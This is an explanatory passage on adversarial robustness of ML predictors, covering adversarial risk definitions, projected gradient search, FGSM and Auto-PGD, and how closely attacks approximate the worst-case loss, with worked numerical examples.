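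Tests on recorded data usually use the recorded y to choose x′, so they assume the better-informed attacker, who knows the outcome. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prefer to assume that nobody has seen the future outcome. They show that seeing the outcome adds at most the average size of the noise to the damage an attacker can do, when the loss is absolute error.

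With redrawn outcomes, the mean and the variance both depend on x′:

J(x′) = (f(x′) − m(x′))² + v(x′).

The attacker now also favours regions where outcomes are noisy. If the variance of a bag's value is x², moving from 1 kg to 1.1 kg raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.21 because the value varies more, even though f is right on average at both weights. A tester looking for faults in the predictor can subtract the variance v(x′) and maximise only the first term.

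With redrawn outcomes, an attacker using gradient search also needs to know how the truth changes with the input, because the gradient of J contains the gradients of m and v. Usually nobody knows these. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the corresponding gradients from data in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, and found the estimates too noisy to use easily in training. With a kept outcome, the attacker needs only the label already in the dataset, which is probably one reason most tests keep it.

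### Log loss

Many models forecast a whole distribution. Write p(y | x′) for the probability, or probability density, that the forecast at x′ gives to the outcome y. The log loss is −log p(y | x′), which is large when the forecast gave little probability to what happened. Adding and subtracting log q(y) inside the average gives

J(x′) = E[log q(y) − log p(y | x′)] + E[−log q(y)].

The first average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the forecast. It is the average amount by which an outcome's log probability under q exceeds its log probability under the forecast, when the outcomes come from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The second average is the entropy of q, which measures how uncertain the outcome is under q. It is the loss that would remain if the forecast were q.

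For example, let q give rain and no rain a probability of 0.5 each, while the forecast gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51 and the entropy is 0.69, which add up to the log loss of 1.20. The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the roles of q and the forecast changes it to 0.37.

If q is fixed, its entropy is constant, so minimising the log loss is the same as minimising the divergence. Arce and colleagues use this objective to steer a whole predictive distribution. If outcomes are redrawn, the entropy varies with x′, and the attacker favours uncertain regions, as under squared loss.

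The two losses can give completely different results for the same target. Suppose the forecast is normal with mean −0.5 and variance 1, and the attacker wants to quadruple the variance without changing the mean. The table shows what the attacker gains by finding inputs that do this.

| Variance of the forecast at x′ | Squared loss | Divergence from target to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original input) | 4 | 0.81 |
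| 2 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under squared loss the attacker does not need to change the input, because the forecast already has the target mean. Under log loss the attacker looks for an input at which the model is less certain, but may not be able to reach one. Arce and colleagues set this kind of target for a Bayesian linear regression trained on only ten observations. With a large sample, almost all the forecast's variance would have been noise that is the same at every input.

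The shape of the target distribution can also matter. An attacker might want the model to forecast −3 or 3 with equal probability. With squared loss, the search would push the forecast toward 0, which is not one of the target values. Log loss avoids this only if the model can produce forecasts with two peaks. If all its forecasts are normal distributions, only the target's mean and variance affect the search. For a classifier, the target probability of every class affects the search.

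### Competing definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which an attacker can cause an error, and researchers disagree about what counts as one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with the prediction at x′. Write h for the classifier and c for the true labelling. An attack succeeds

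- under the kept-label definition, if h(x′) differs from c(x);
- under the error-region definition, if h(x′) differs from c(x′);
- under the prediction-change definition, if h(x′) differs from h(x).

Mądry and colleagues keep the original input's label, as does *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced a widely used training method. Szegedy and colleagues look for changes in the classifier's prediction. The three definitions agree if the classifier classifies every original input correctly and no change in the feasible set alters the true label.

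*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter test. An attack counts only if the classifier is right at x and wrong at x′, and a reference labeller, such as a person, gives both inputs the same label. Mistakes at x count as ordinary errors.

A case with one covariate separates the definitions. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true label be 1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let the attacker move x by at most 0.1. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) uses essentially this example to show that a classifier with no ordinary errors can have a kept-label risk of 2ε, or 20% here. The same arithmetic gives the risks of two worse classifiers, in per cent:

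| Classifier | Ordinary error | Kept label | Error region | Prediction change | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 (exactly right) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.6 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Always answers 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Under the kept-label definition, the exact classifier is no better than one with a misplaced threshold. A classifier that ignores its input is the best under the prediction-change definition and also gets a perfect score on Suggala and colleagues' measure, which is why they add that measure to the ordinary error.

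Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions can be much further apart than this. They studied rules that answer yes when every variable on a list equals 1, applied to random strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the true list has five variables and a learner has mistakenly added 95 more. Changing the learned rule's prediction takes 50 flips on average, so the rule looks very robust. Causing an error takes six flips at most, because the attacker only has to set the five true variables to 1. The right answer is then yes, and the learned rule still says no. (The sixth flip covers the rare case in which the other 95 variables are already 1.)

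"Adversarial Risk and Robustness: General Definitions and Implications for the Uniform Distribution" recommends the error-region definition as the default and treats the other two as approximations to use when nobody knows the correct label at x′. The error-region definition is lenient only if the classifier is exactly right. For uniformly random strings of n bits, the paper proves that an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by changing about 1.17√n bits, or about 117 bits when n is 10,000. The proof doesn't cover photographs or loan records, whose distributions are far from uniform.

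For numerical forecasts, Peng and Yang compare the forecast at x′ with the true mean at x, which is a kept outcome without the noise. Write f̂ for the fitted predictor and f for the truth. Then

|f̂(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)|.

The first term on the right is the predictor's error at x′, and the second is the change in the true outcome between x and x′. For the grain predictor f(x) = 2x, the whole error of 0.20 comes from the second term. More data reduces the first term but not the second.

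Peng and Yang work out what this means for the best possible method. If the true function has bounded slopes, its worst-case risk for absolute errors is of the order

r + n^(−β/(2β + d)),

where r is the largest change the attacker can make, n the number of training observations, d the number of covariates, and β the smoothness of the true function (roughly, how many derivatives it has). With two covariates, β = 2 and a million observations, the second term is about 0.01, ignoring constants. Once r is well above that, collecting more data hardly helps.

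Pang and colleagues object to keeping the original outcome because the true distribution of y is then generally not the most robust predictor of y, which they consider a paradox. They propose redrawing the outcomes instead. They prove that if the loss is a proper distance, the two risks differ by at most a constant C, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true distribution within the feasible set.

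They also trained a small network on simulated data for which C was about 0.12. Minimising the kept-outcome risk at first lowered the redrawn-outcome risk too. After the kept-outcome risk fell below 0.12, the redrawn-outcome risk began to rise because the network was becoming flatter than the true function. The grain example has the same structure, with the lazy predictor as the extreme case.

### Changes that alter the true label

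The kept-label definition does no harm if the feasible set is small enough. Suggala and colleagues state this as a margin condition, which requires the best possible classifier to give each input the same label as every point within distance ε of it. If the condition holds, minimising the kept-label risk together with the ordinary error still leads to a best possible classifier. Otherwise, if the attacked loss has enough weight, the resulting classifier makes more ordinary errors than necessary.

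They checked this with simulated points in two squares two units apart. Points in the right-hand square have label 1 with probability 0.7, and points in the left-hand square have the other label with the same probability, so no classifier can get below 30% error. A boundary halfway between the squares is at least one unit from every point. The trained classifiers had an error of 30% for L∞ budgets of up to 1, but the error could be higher for larger budgets.

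Suggala and colleagues left open whether standard image datasets meet the margin condition at the usual budgets. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, now seems not to meet it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Their best model classified 74% of the attacked images correctly. From a small study with human viewers, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture showed a horse.

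People would therefore score about 90% on this test, so the model falls about 16 percentage points short of people and 26 short of a perfect score. The share of spoiled images is probably lower in attacks on ordinary networks. These images were made by attacking a robust model, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such images fooled people more easily.

### Misreporting and real change

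The right definition depends on whether the attacker changes the thing that the covariates describe. The winery that declares false measurements does not change its wine, and a borrower who triples their stated income is no more likely to repay. In such cases the tester should keep the outcome of the original input, however big the lie. The false record may be identical to that of an honest applicant with a high income, in which case no predictor can tell the two apart, but the lender still loses money.

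Other changes to the input also change the true probability of the outcome. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes an insurer that predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. A customer who picks a different colour lowers only the predicted probability of a claim, but installing safety features lowers the true probability too, so the tester should redraw the outcome in that case.

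The example also shows that a tester cannot simply redraw outcomes from the distribution in the data. Suppose owners of white cars make fewer claims because cautious people tend to buy white cars. Outcomes redrawn for "white" would then include fewer claims, even though buying a white car does not make a reckless driver more cautious. The tester has to redraw outcomes from the distribution that would follow the change, which requires some knowledge of what causes what.

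Kühne and colleagues show that an insurer can protect itself by predicting from only the direct causes of the outcome. If the outcome is a function of those causes plus independent noise, and the insurer has learned that function, the expected squared loss equals the variance of the noise whatever customers actually do. The predictor is still vulnerable to misreporting, because a customer can claim safety features that the car lacks.

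Some changes in behaviour are real but temporary. Kühne and colleagues mention research on insurers that monitor drivers for a limited period to set their premiums. Drivers behaved differently while they were monitored, and the predictions became less accurate. An outcome redrawn at the monitored behaviour would be too favourable, because the insurer pays for accidents that happen after the monitoring ends.

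This distinction also resolves Pang and colleagues' paradox. If the object has changed, they are right that nobody should penalise a predictor for reporting the new truth. If only the report has changed, the kept-outcome result is not paradoxical, because a perfect forecast from honest reports need not be the best forecast from dishonest ones. Suppose that three quarters of the bags labelled 1.1 kg hold 1.1 kg and the rest hold 1 kg. The best forecast for a bag with that label is 0.75 × $2.20 + 0.25 × $2.00 = $2.15, so f(x) = 2x is five cents too high. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) recommends this kind of average for classifiers. The defender draws many originals x that could lie behind the observed x′ and averages the predictions for them. The weights depend on how attackers behave, which the defender has to guess.

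### When the attacker's target is uncertain

In the running example, the attacker's target was a prediction of 3. Suppose instead that the defender doesn't know the target and models it as normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The attacker knows the target and has an L2 budget of 0.2, which is enough to move the prediction from −0.5 to anywhere between −0.95 and −0.05.

The defender can work out the attack for each possible target. With probability 0.70 the target lies above −0.05, and the attacker submits (0.41, 0.18). With probability 0.17 it lies below −0.95, and the attacker submits (0.59, −0.18). With probability 0.13 the attacker can reach the target and stops there. To the defender, the attack x′ is therefore a random variable. With a budget this small, the distribution of x′ depends mostly on which side of the current prediction the target lies, and very little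 on its distance.

If the attacker is the one who is unsure what to aim for, and minimises the squared loss averaged over the same normal distribution, only the distribution's mean of 1 affects the attack, which is always (0.41, 0.18). A defender who wrongly assumes that the attacker is unsure would therefore prepare for one attack when there are many.

*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) considers attackers who weigh gains against costs. The defender puts probability distributions on the attacker's gains, costs, beliefs and appetite for risk, simulates many attackers from these distributions, and finds the best attack for each. The defender then estimates each attack's probability as the share of simulated attackers for whom it is best.

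*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes the attacker by a probability distribution p(x′ | x, θ) over altered inputs, where θ stands for the model's parameters. A defender can build this distribution by randomising the settings of projected gradient search or by mixing several attack methods. Bayes' rule combines it with the distribution of honest inputs to give the probability of each original x behind an observed x′. In the grain buyer's forecast of $2.15, those probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. However, p(x′ | x, θ) usually has no formula when an attack runs through many optimisation steps, so the defender can simulate the attack but cannot easily compute how likely a given x′ was.

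## How does projected gradient search find a bad input?

With two covariates, an attacker could simply try every feasible input on a fine grid. For an image with 784 pixels, trying just two values for each would already mean about 10²³⁶ images. Projected gradient search looks at far fewer inputs, because it uses the slope of the objective at one input to choose the next:

1. Set x′ to the original covariate vector x, or to a random point in the feasible set.
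2. Compute g, the gradient of the attacker's objective at x′.
3. Move x′ a short way in the direction that improves the objective fastest.
4. If x′ has left the feasible set, replace it with the nearest feasible point. This is the projection.
5. If x′ beats every earlier point, keep a copy of it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the allotted steps run out, then submit the best point.

Write P for the projection, α for the step size and s(g) for the direction of the step. One round of the search is then

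x′ ← P(x′ + α s(g)).

An attacker who minimises the distance to a target prediction subtracts the step instead of adding it. For a neural network, each round takes about one forward and one backward pass.

Mądry and colleagues start the search from random points, while Arce and colleagues start from the original covariates and submit the last point, without step 5. Keeping the best point takes almost no extra computation and protects the attacker from steps that weaken the attack.

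### The steepest step

A small change δ alters the objective by about g·δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all covariates. The best δ of size α depends on which norm we use to measure size. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the best δ for each of the three usual norms.

Under L2, g·δ is the product of the lengths of g and δ and the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, so δ = αg/‖g‖₂.

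Under an L∞ constraint, each covariate can change by up to α, independently of the others. Each should therefore change by the full α in the direction that increases the objective, which gives δᵢ = α sign(gᵢ).

An L1 constraint limits the total absolute change across all covariates. Changing covariate i by one unit gains the attacker |gᵢ|, so the attacker should put the entire change into the covariate with the largest |gᵢ|.

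At the start of the running example the gradient is (1, −2). With α = 0.04, the steps are:

| Norm | Steepest step | Approximate gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.120 |
| L2 | (0.018, −0.036) | 0.089 |
| L1 | (0, −0.04) | 0.080 |

All three rules ignore the size of the gradient and use only its direction or signs. This helps with neural networks, whose gradients can be tiny far from a decision boundary, because even a tiny gradient produces a full step. The drawback is that the steps do not get shorter as the search nears a maximum.

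The L1 rule is too slow for images because it changes one pixel value at a time. A step can change more values if it accounts for their limited range. Once the most useful value reaches 0 or 1, the rest of the L1 budget should go to the next most useful one, and so on. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move about 0.5 on average before reaching its limit, so a budget of 12 pushes about 24 of them to their limits. Croce and Hein's attack starts with even broader steps, which change a fifth of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, and narrows them as the search goes on.

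### Returning to the feasible set

Let v be the proposed change from the original input. The projection replaces v with the feasible change closest to it in straight-line distance.

For an L∞ budget, the projection is clipping, which sets any component above ε to ε and any component below −ε to −ε. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) notes that the original PGD attack used the same operation under that name. If each covariate also has a limited range, it must stay inside two intervals, and clipping to their overlap is still an exact projection.

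For an L2 budget it means rescaling. If v is longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖v‖₂.

An L1 budget calls for soft-thresholding: move every component towards zero by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, with λ chosen so that the absolute values add up to ε. With a budget of 0.1, the change (0.09, −0.05) becomes (0.07, −0.03), with λ = 0.02. The change (0.12, −0.01) becomes (0.10, 0), so the smaller component disappears. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives the rule with a Lagrange multiplier. The problem becomes

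minimise ½‖z − v‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

which splits into a separate problem for each component. Moving a component towards zero by λ is the best trade between staying close to v and reducing the L1 size.

### A search by hand

In the running example, the search starts at (0.5, 0), where the loss is 0.25. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1 and takes sign steps of 0.04.

| Step | Gradient before the step | Proposed input | After clipping | Prediction | Loss |
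|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −2) | (0.54, −0.04) | (0.54, −0.04) | −0.62 | 0.384 |
| 2 | (1.24, −2.48) | (0.58, −0.08) | (0.58, −0.08) | −0.74 | 0.548 |
| 3 | (1.48, −2.96) | (0.62, −0.12) | (0.6, −0.1) | −0.80 | 0.640 |

A fourth step proposes (0.64, −0.14), and clipping brings it straight back to (0.6, −0.1). The search has finished.

With an L2 budget of 0.1 and normalised steps of 0.04, the search moves in the direction of the gradient instead. The loss is 0.347 after the first step and 0.461 after the second. The third step exceeds the budget, so the search scales the perturbation back to length 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.524. The final input is about (0.545, −0.089).

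### Why rescaling and then clipping is not a projection

Many covariates have a limited range as well as a budget. With an L2 budget, rescaling the change to length ε and then clipping any covariate outside its range gives a feasible point, though usually not the nearest one. The point is feasible because clipping can only shrink the change.

Suppose that x₂ in the running example cannot fall below −0.05, and the L2 budget is again 0.1. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 proposes the change (0.1, −0.2), which breaks both limits. Here are three ways to bring it back:

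| Method | Change | L2 length | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.045, −0.05) | 0.067 | 0.416 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.089, −0.045) | 0.100 | 0.461 |
| Exact projection | (0.087, −0.05) | 0.100 | 0.471 |

In the first row, rescaling shrinks x₁'s share of the budget to make room for a large fall in x₂. Clipping then undoes most of that fall, and the budget this frees goes unused. More steps of the same kind hardly help. The loss settles at about 0.423, below the worst case of 0.471 within these limits. Smaller steps would narrow the gap.

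Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, describe the opposite order, clipping first and rescaling second, as a method that at least finds a feasible point. The point is feasible because rescaling moves it back towards the original input, which lies inside every range. In the table, this order uses the full budget but leaves x₂ short of its limit.

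The exact projection also divides the change by some factor and then clips it:

zᵢ = clip(vᵢ/(1 + μ), lowest allowed change, highest allowed change).

Unlike plain rescaling, the choice of μ takes the clipping into account. If clipping alone brings the change within budget, μ is 0. Otherwise, μ is the value at which the change has length ε after clipping. In the example, this means multiplying the proposed change by 0.87, whereas plain rescaling multiplies it by 0.45. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) shows how to calculate such a factor directly, using the fact that the squared length after clipping is a piecewise linear function of the squared factor.

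The same problem is worse under L1, where attacks make large changes to a few pixels and so reach the limits of the pixel range more often. Croce and Hein proved that projecting in two stages, first onto the L1 ball and then onto the pixel ranges, never gives a larger L1 change than the exact projection and often gives a smaller one. A search that projects this way therefore can't reach part of the feasible set. The exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute. When they used it in several L1 attacks, it raised the loss and lowered the accuracy of the attacked networks in almost all cases.

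Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested a cruder shortcut, which is to enforce a constraint only after the search ends. They added a cap on how much L1 attacks on image classifiers could change any single pixel value. Some attacks met the cap at every step through an exact projection, which soft-thresholds and clips together and finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval. They ran other attacks without the cap and clipped the finished images to meet it. Projecting during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success than clipping at the end. An attack that meets the cap during the search can spread its budget over other pixels, whereas clipping at the end removes part of the attack without replacing it.

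In the main tests, on 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, capping the change to each pixel at 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of the uncapped attacks' success. The uncapped attacks' large changes to single pixels were mostly unnecessary.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is projected gradient search under L∞ with one step of size ε from the original input:

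x′ = x + ε sign(g).

The single step needs no projection onto the L∞ ball because it ends at a corner of the ball. Pixel values may still need clipping to their valid range. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the step goes from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, −0.1), where the longer search also ended.

This is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which treats the loss as linear. The result is exact for logistic regression, because the model's score is linear and the loss always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class. For other networks it is an approximation, but the attack often still works. Changing each pixel by 0.25 made a maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

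The approximation fails when the loss bends within the budget. Take a predictor for which changing one covariate by d gives a loss of

0.25 + d − 10d².

The slope at d = 0 is 1, so with a budget of 0.1 FGSM moves to d = 0.1. The loss there is 0.25, the same as before the attack. The highest loss within the budget is 0.275, at d = 0.05. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) makes the general point that FGSM explores the feasible set poorly because it changes inputs by a fixed amount. With smaller steps, the search can measure the slope again along the way and turn back if it passes the peak.

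### The exact worst case for a linear predictor

A linear predictor needs no search at all. Let β be its coefficients and r = f(x) − y its residual, the error at the original input. A change δ turns the residual into r + β·δ. By the definition of the dual norm ‖β‖\*, the attacker can make β·δ any number between −ε‖β‖\* and ε‖β‖\*. The squared error is largest when β·δ has the same sign as r and is as large as possible, so the worst-case loss is

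(|r| + ε‖β‖\*)².

In the running example |r| is 0.5. With ε = 0.1 the formula gives:

- under L∞, (0.5 + 0.1 × 3)² = 0.64, at (0.6, −0.1);
- under L2, (0.5 + 0.1 × √5)² ≈ 0.524, at about (0.545, −0.089);
- under L1, (0.5 + 0.1 × 2)² = 0.49, at (0.5, −0.1).

The hand searches therefore found the true worst cases. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the average of this expression over a dataset as the worst-case risk of a linear regression.

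Expanding the square gives r² + 2ε|r|‖β‖\* + ε²‖β‖\*². The middle term grows with |r|, so the same budget increases the loss more where the predictor's error is already larger. Under L∞, the attack adds 0.39 to the loss when the residual is 0.5 and 1.29 when it is 2.

The formula assumes that the feasible set is a whole norm ball. If some covariates are fixed or near the edge of their range, the formula gives only an upper limit on the damage.

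### Moving a linear prediction to a wanted value

An attacker who wants a prediction p has to close the gap p − f(x). Since a budget of ε moves the prediction by at most ε‖β‖\*, the smallest sufficient budget is

|p − f(x)| / ‖β‖\*.

Under L2, the shortest change that closes the gap is

δ = (p − f(x)) β / ‖β‖₂².

To move the running example from −0.5 to 3, the attacker needs δ = 3.5 × (−1, 2)/5 = (−0.7, 1.4), which has length 1.57. The new input is (−0.2, 1.4), and the prediction there is 0.2 + 2.8 = 3. Under L∞, the attacker would need only to lower x₁ and raise x₂ by 1.17 each, and under L1, to raise x₂ alone by 1.75.

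If the budget is too small, the attacker's best option is to use all of it in the same direction. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the prediction stops at −0.28, which is 3.28 short of the target.

Ranges can also put a value out of reach. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) solves this version of the problem as one step of a larger attack. This step finds the nearest point within the ranges where a linear function takes the wanted value. If there is no such point, the answer is the corner of the permitted box where the function comes closest to that value, with each covariate at whichever limit moves the function toward it. If both covariates in the running example have to stay between 0 and 1, the highest possible prediction is 2, at (0, 1), so an attacker who wants 3 and has no other limit gets closest with that input.

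### Step size and number of steps

The step size and the number of steps have to suit the perturbation budget ε, the radius of the L∞ ball being searched. If ε is 0.1, two sign steps of 0.04 from the original input cannot reach the edge of the ball. A search from a random start may need to cross the whole ball, a distance of up to 2ε in each covariate.

Steps that are too large can also keep the search from reaching the peak. On the curved loss above, sign steps of 0.02 take d to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The slope is negative at 0.06, so the search goes back to 0.04 and then alternates between the two points forever. The loss is 0.274 at both, and the search never reaches the peak of 0.275 between them. The difference is trivial here, but it grows with the step size. Steps of 0.1 alternate between 0 and 0.1 and never increase the loss.

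A momentum term steadies the search by adding part of the previous move to the current one, so that moves in a consistent direction reinforce each other and moves back and forth partly cancel. It helps little when the gradients are uninformative. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers whose small, unstable gradients make each PGD step unreliable.

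More steps do not always help. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps. But some searches can still be improving after the average has levelled off. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, an automatic version of the search, for up to 500 steps on 88 small photographs and up to 1,000 steps on 85 larger ones. The number of steps it took to reach its best point varied widely from image to image. The default limit in the standard package was mostly too low, and even the longer runs were sometimes too short. Liang and colleagues propose a general-purpose solver that checks how close the search is to a stationary point, which gives the tester some reason to stop other than an arbitrary step count.

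### Automatic step sizes: Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The user chooses only the number of steps. The search begins with large steps to explore the feasible set and shortens them when they stop improving the objective.

Each round first computes an ordinary projected step, z, from the current point xₖ. It then mixes that step with the previous move:

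xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The second projection is necessary because the added momentum can carry the point outside the feasible set.

The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the ball. At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve it. In a search of 100 steps these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals get shorter because small steps near the end need less time to prove themselves. The algorithm halves the step size if either

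- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best value has not improved since.

At least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. Shorter steps cover a smaller area, so it makes sense to search near the best candidate.

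Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks built to resist L∞ attacks. They ran PGD with and without momentum at three fixed step sizes, and gave every attack the same number of steps. When all the attacks maximised cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed versions on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD leaving the networks at 54.00% accuracy, compared with 54.84% for the most successful fixed version. Auto-PGD is probably useful mainly because nobody has to tune it. A tester who uses one fixed step size for every network will sometimes choose badly, and a developer who wants the defence to look strong has little reason to look for a better one.

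### Starting points and restarts

The gradient of the squared loss with respect to the input is

2(f(x′) − y) × (gradient of f at x′).

If the prediction is exactly right, the loss is at its minimum and the first factor is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. Suppose the outcome in the running example is −0.5 instead of 0. The search starts at a loss of 0 and every proposed step is (0, 0), so the predictor appears safe. Yet with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can raise the loss to 0.09 at either (0.6, −0.1) or (0.4, 0.1).

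In real data, a forecast rarely equals its target y exactly, but a tester can make this happen by accident. A tester looking for the largest change in a forecast might use the original forecast as y, so every search starts with a zero residual. Starting each search at a random input fixes this, because the residual there is almost never zero.

An attacker who wants a particular prediction does not have this problem. In the gradient that Arce and colleagues derive, the corresponding factor is the gap between the prediction and the target, which is zero only when the attacker already has the wanted prediction.

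Restarting from several random points also helps when the feasible set is lopsided. Suppose the outcome is 0 again, x₁ can range from 0 to 0.55, and x₂ can range from 0 to 0.5. From the original input (0.5, 0), following the gradient pushes the prediction further down. The search ends at (0.55, 0) with a loss of 0.30, because x₂ cannot fall and x₁ can rise only slightly. The worst case is the opposite corner, (0, 0.5), where the prediction and the loss are both 1. To get there from the original input, the search would have to pass through points where the prediction is right and the loss is zero.

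A search from a random point ends in the better corner whenever the prediction at that point is positive, which happens for about 72% of starting points. With five random starts, the chance that none reaches that corner is below 0.2%. The attacker then submits the best result of the five.

To choose its starting point, Croce and Hein's L1 attack searches with three times the real budget for the first 30% of its steps and twice the budget for the next 30%, before moving into the true feasible set. The worst L1 inputs tend to lie on thin edges of the set, which are hard to find from inside but easy to approach from a larger ball.

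### What the search guarantees

The guarantee for projected gradient search applies to plain gradient steps, x′ ← P(x′ + αg), without signs or normalisation. It requires the feasible set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Norm balls and ranges are convex, but sets restricted to whole numbers or categories are not.

The objective J also has to be smooth: there must be a constant M such that moving the input by a distance t never changes the gradient by more than Mt. Let d be the actual move, after projection. Smoothness limits how far J can fall below a straight-line prediction:

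J(x′ + d) ≥ J(x′) + g·d − (M/2)‖d‖₂².

The projection chose the feasible point nearest to x′ + αg, and for a convex set this implies that

g·d ≥ ‖d‖₂²/α.

Putting the two together,

J(x′ + d) ≥ J(x′) + (1/α − M/2)‖d‖₂².

If α is below 2/M, the bracket is positive, so the objective J rises at every step that moves the input. J cannot rise forever in a bounded feasible set, so the moves must shrink towards zero. The search therefore approaches the stationary points of the problem, where no small feasible move improves the objective to first order. The corner (0.55, 0) in the lopsided example is a stationary point, even though its loss is less than a third of the worst-case loss.

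On the curved loss, M is 20 and the limit on the step size is 0.1. A plain step of 0.05 reaches the peak in one step. With steps of 0.12 and a budget of 0.1, the search alternates between d = 0.1 and d = −0.02 and never finds a higher loss than that of the original input.

For neural networks, M is usually unknown. Many networks also use activation functions with kinks, where the gradient jumps, so no finite M exists.

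Sign steps lack the guarantee because they stay the same length near a maximum. A sign step of size α gains about α‖g‖₁, but curvature can subtract up to (M/2)α²n, where n is the number of covariates. Near a maximum the gradient is almost zero, so the amount subtracted can exceed the gain. Shrinking the step size fixes this, which is one reason for Auto-PGD's halving rule.

When constraints tie covariates together, a projected sign step can lower the loss whatever the step size. Suppose that the gradient is (3, 1) and that any rise in x₁ forces x₂ to fall by twice as much. Moving in the feasible direction (1, −2) raises the loss at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1, and a plain gradient step projected onto the line of feasible inputs moves in this direction. But the sign step is (1, 1), and its projection is (−0.2, 0.4), which lowers the loss. The sign step gives both covariates equal weight, although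 the loss is three times as sensitive to x₁, so the projected step raises x₂ at the expense of x₁. This cannot happen for an L∞ ball with ranges, because clipping shortens each covariate's move without reversing it.

In practice, few projected steps seem to fail to lower the loss under an L∞ budget. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to the inputs they receive. The attack minimised a loss over 500 steps and clipped the changes after each one. They also ran a version that rejected every update that failed to lower the loss after clipping. It rejected between 3.18% and 3.41% of the updates, depending on how the classifier adjusted itself, and the attack's success rate fell by at most 0.38 percentage points.

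These figures count every failed update, whatever the cause. The attack also used a second gradient meant to keep it hidden, and its steps may sometimes have been too long, so clipping alone probably made fewer than 3% of updates fail. The experiment tested only one kind of attack with one simple projection, and did not test feasible sets with rules that link covariates.

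## How close does the search come to the true worst case?

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If it finds an input with a loss of 0.64, the worst-case loss is at least 0.64, but it could be higher because the search may have missed a worse input. For classifiers, testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. This figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under worst-case inputs. A weak search therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, whichever measure is reported.

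Gradient search can fall well short of the worst case even for a linear predictor. In the running example, the prediction at (0.5, 0) is −0.5. Suppose the outcome is −0.6, so the prediction is 0.1 too high. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker raise or lower the prediction by up to 0.3. Raising it by 0.3 makes the error 0.4 and the loss 0.16, while lowering it by 0.3 makes the error −0.2 and the loss 0.04. These two losses occur at opposite corners of the square of allowed inputs, and both are local maxima. The error is zero along a line between them, and the search climbs to the corner on the same side of that line as its starting point. It reaches 0.16 from the original input, but from a random point in the square it ends at 0.04 a quarter of the time, which understates the worst-case loss by a factor of four.

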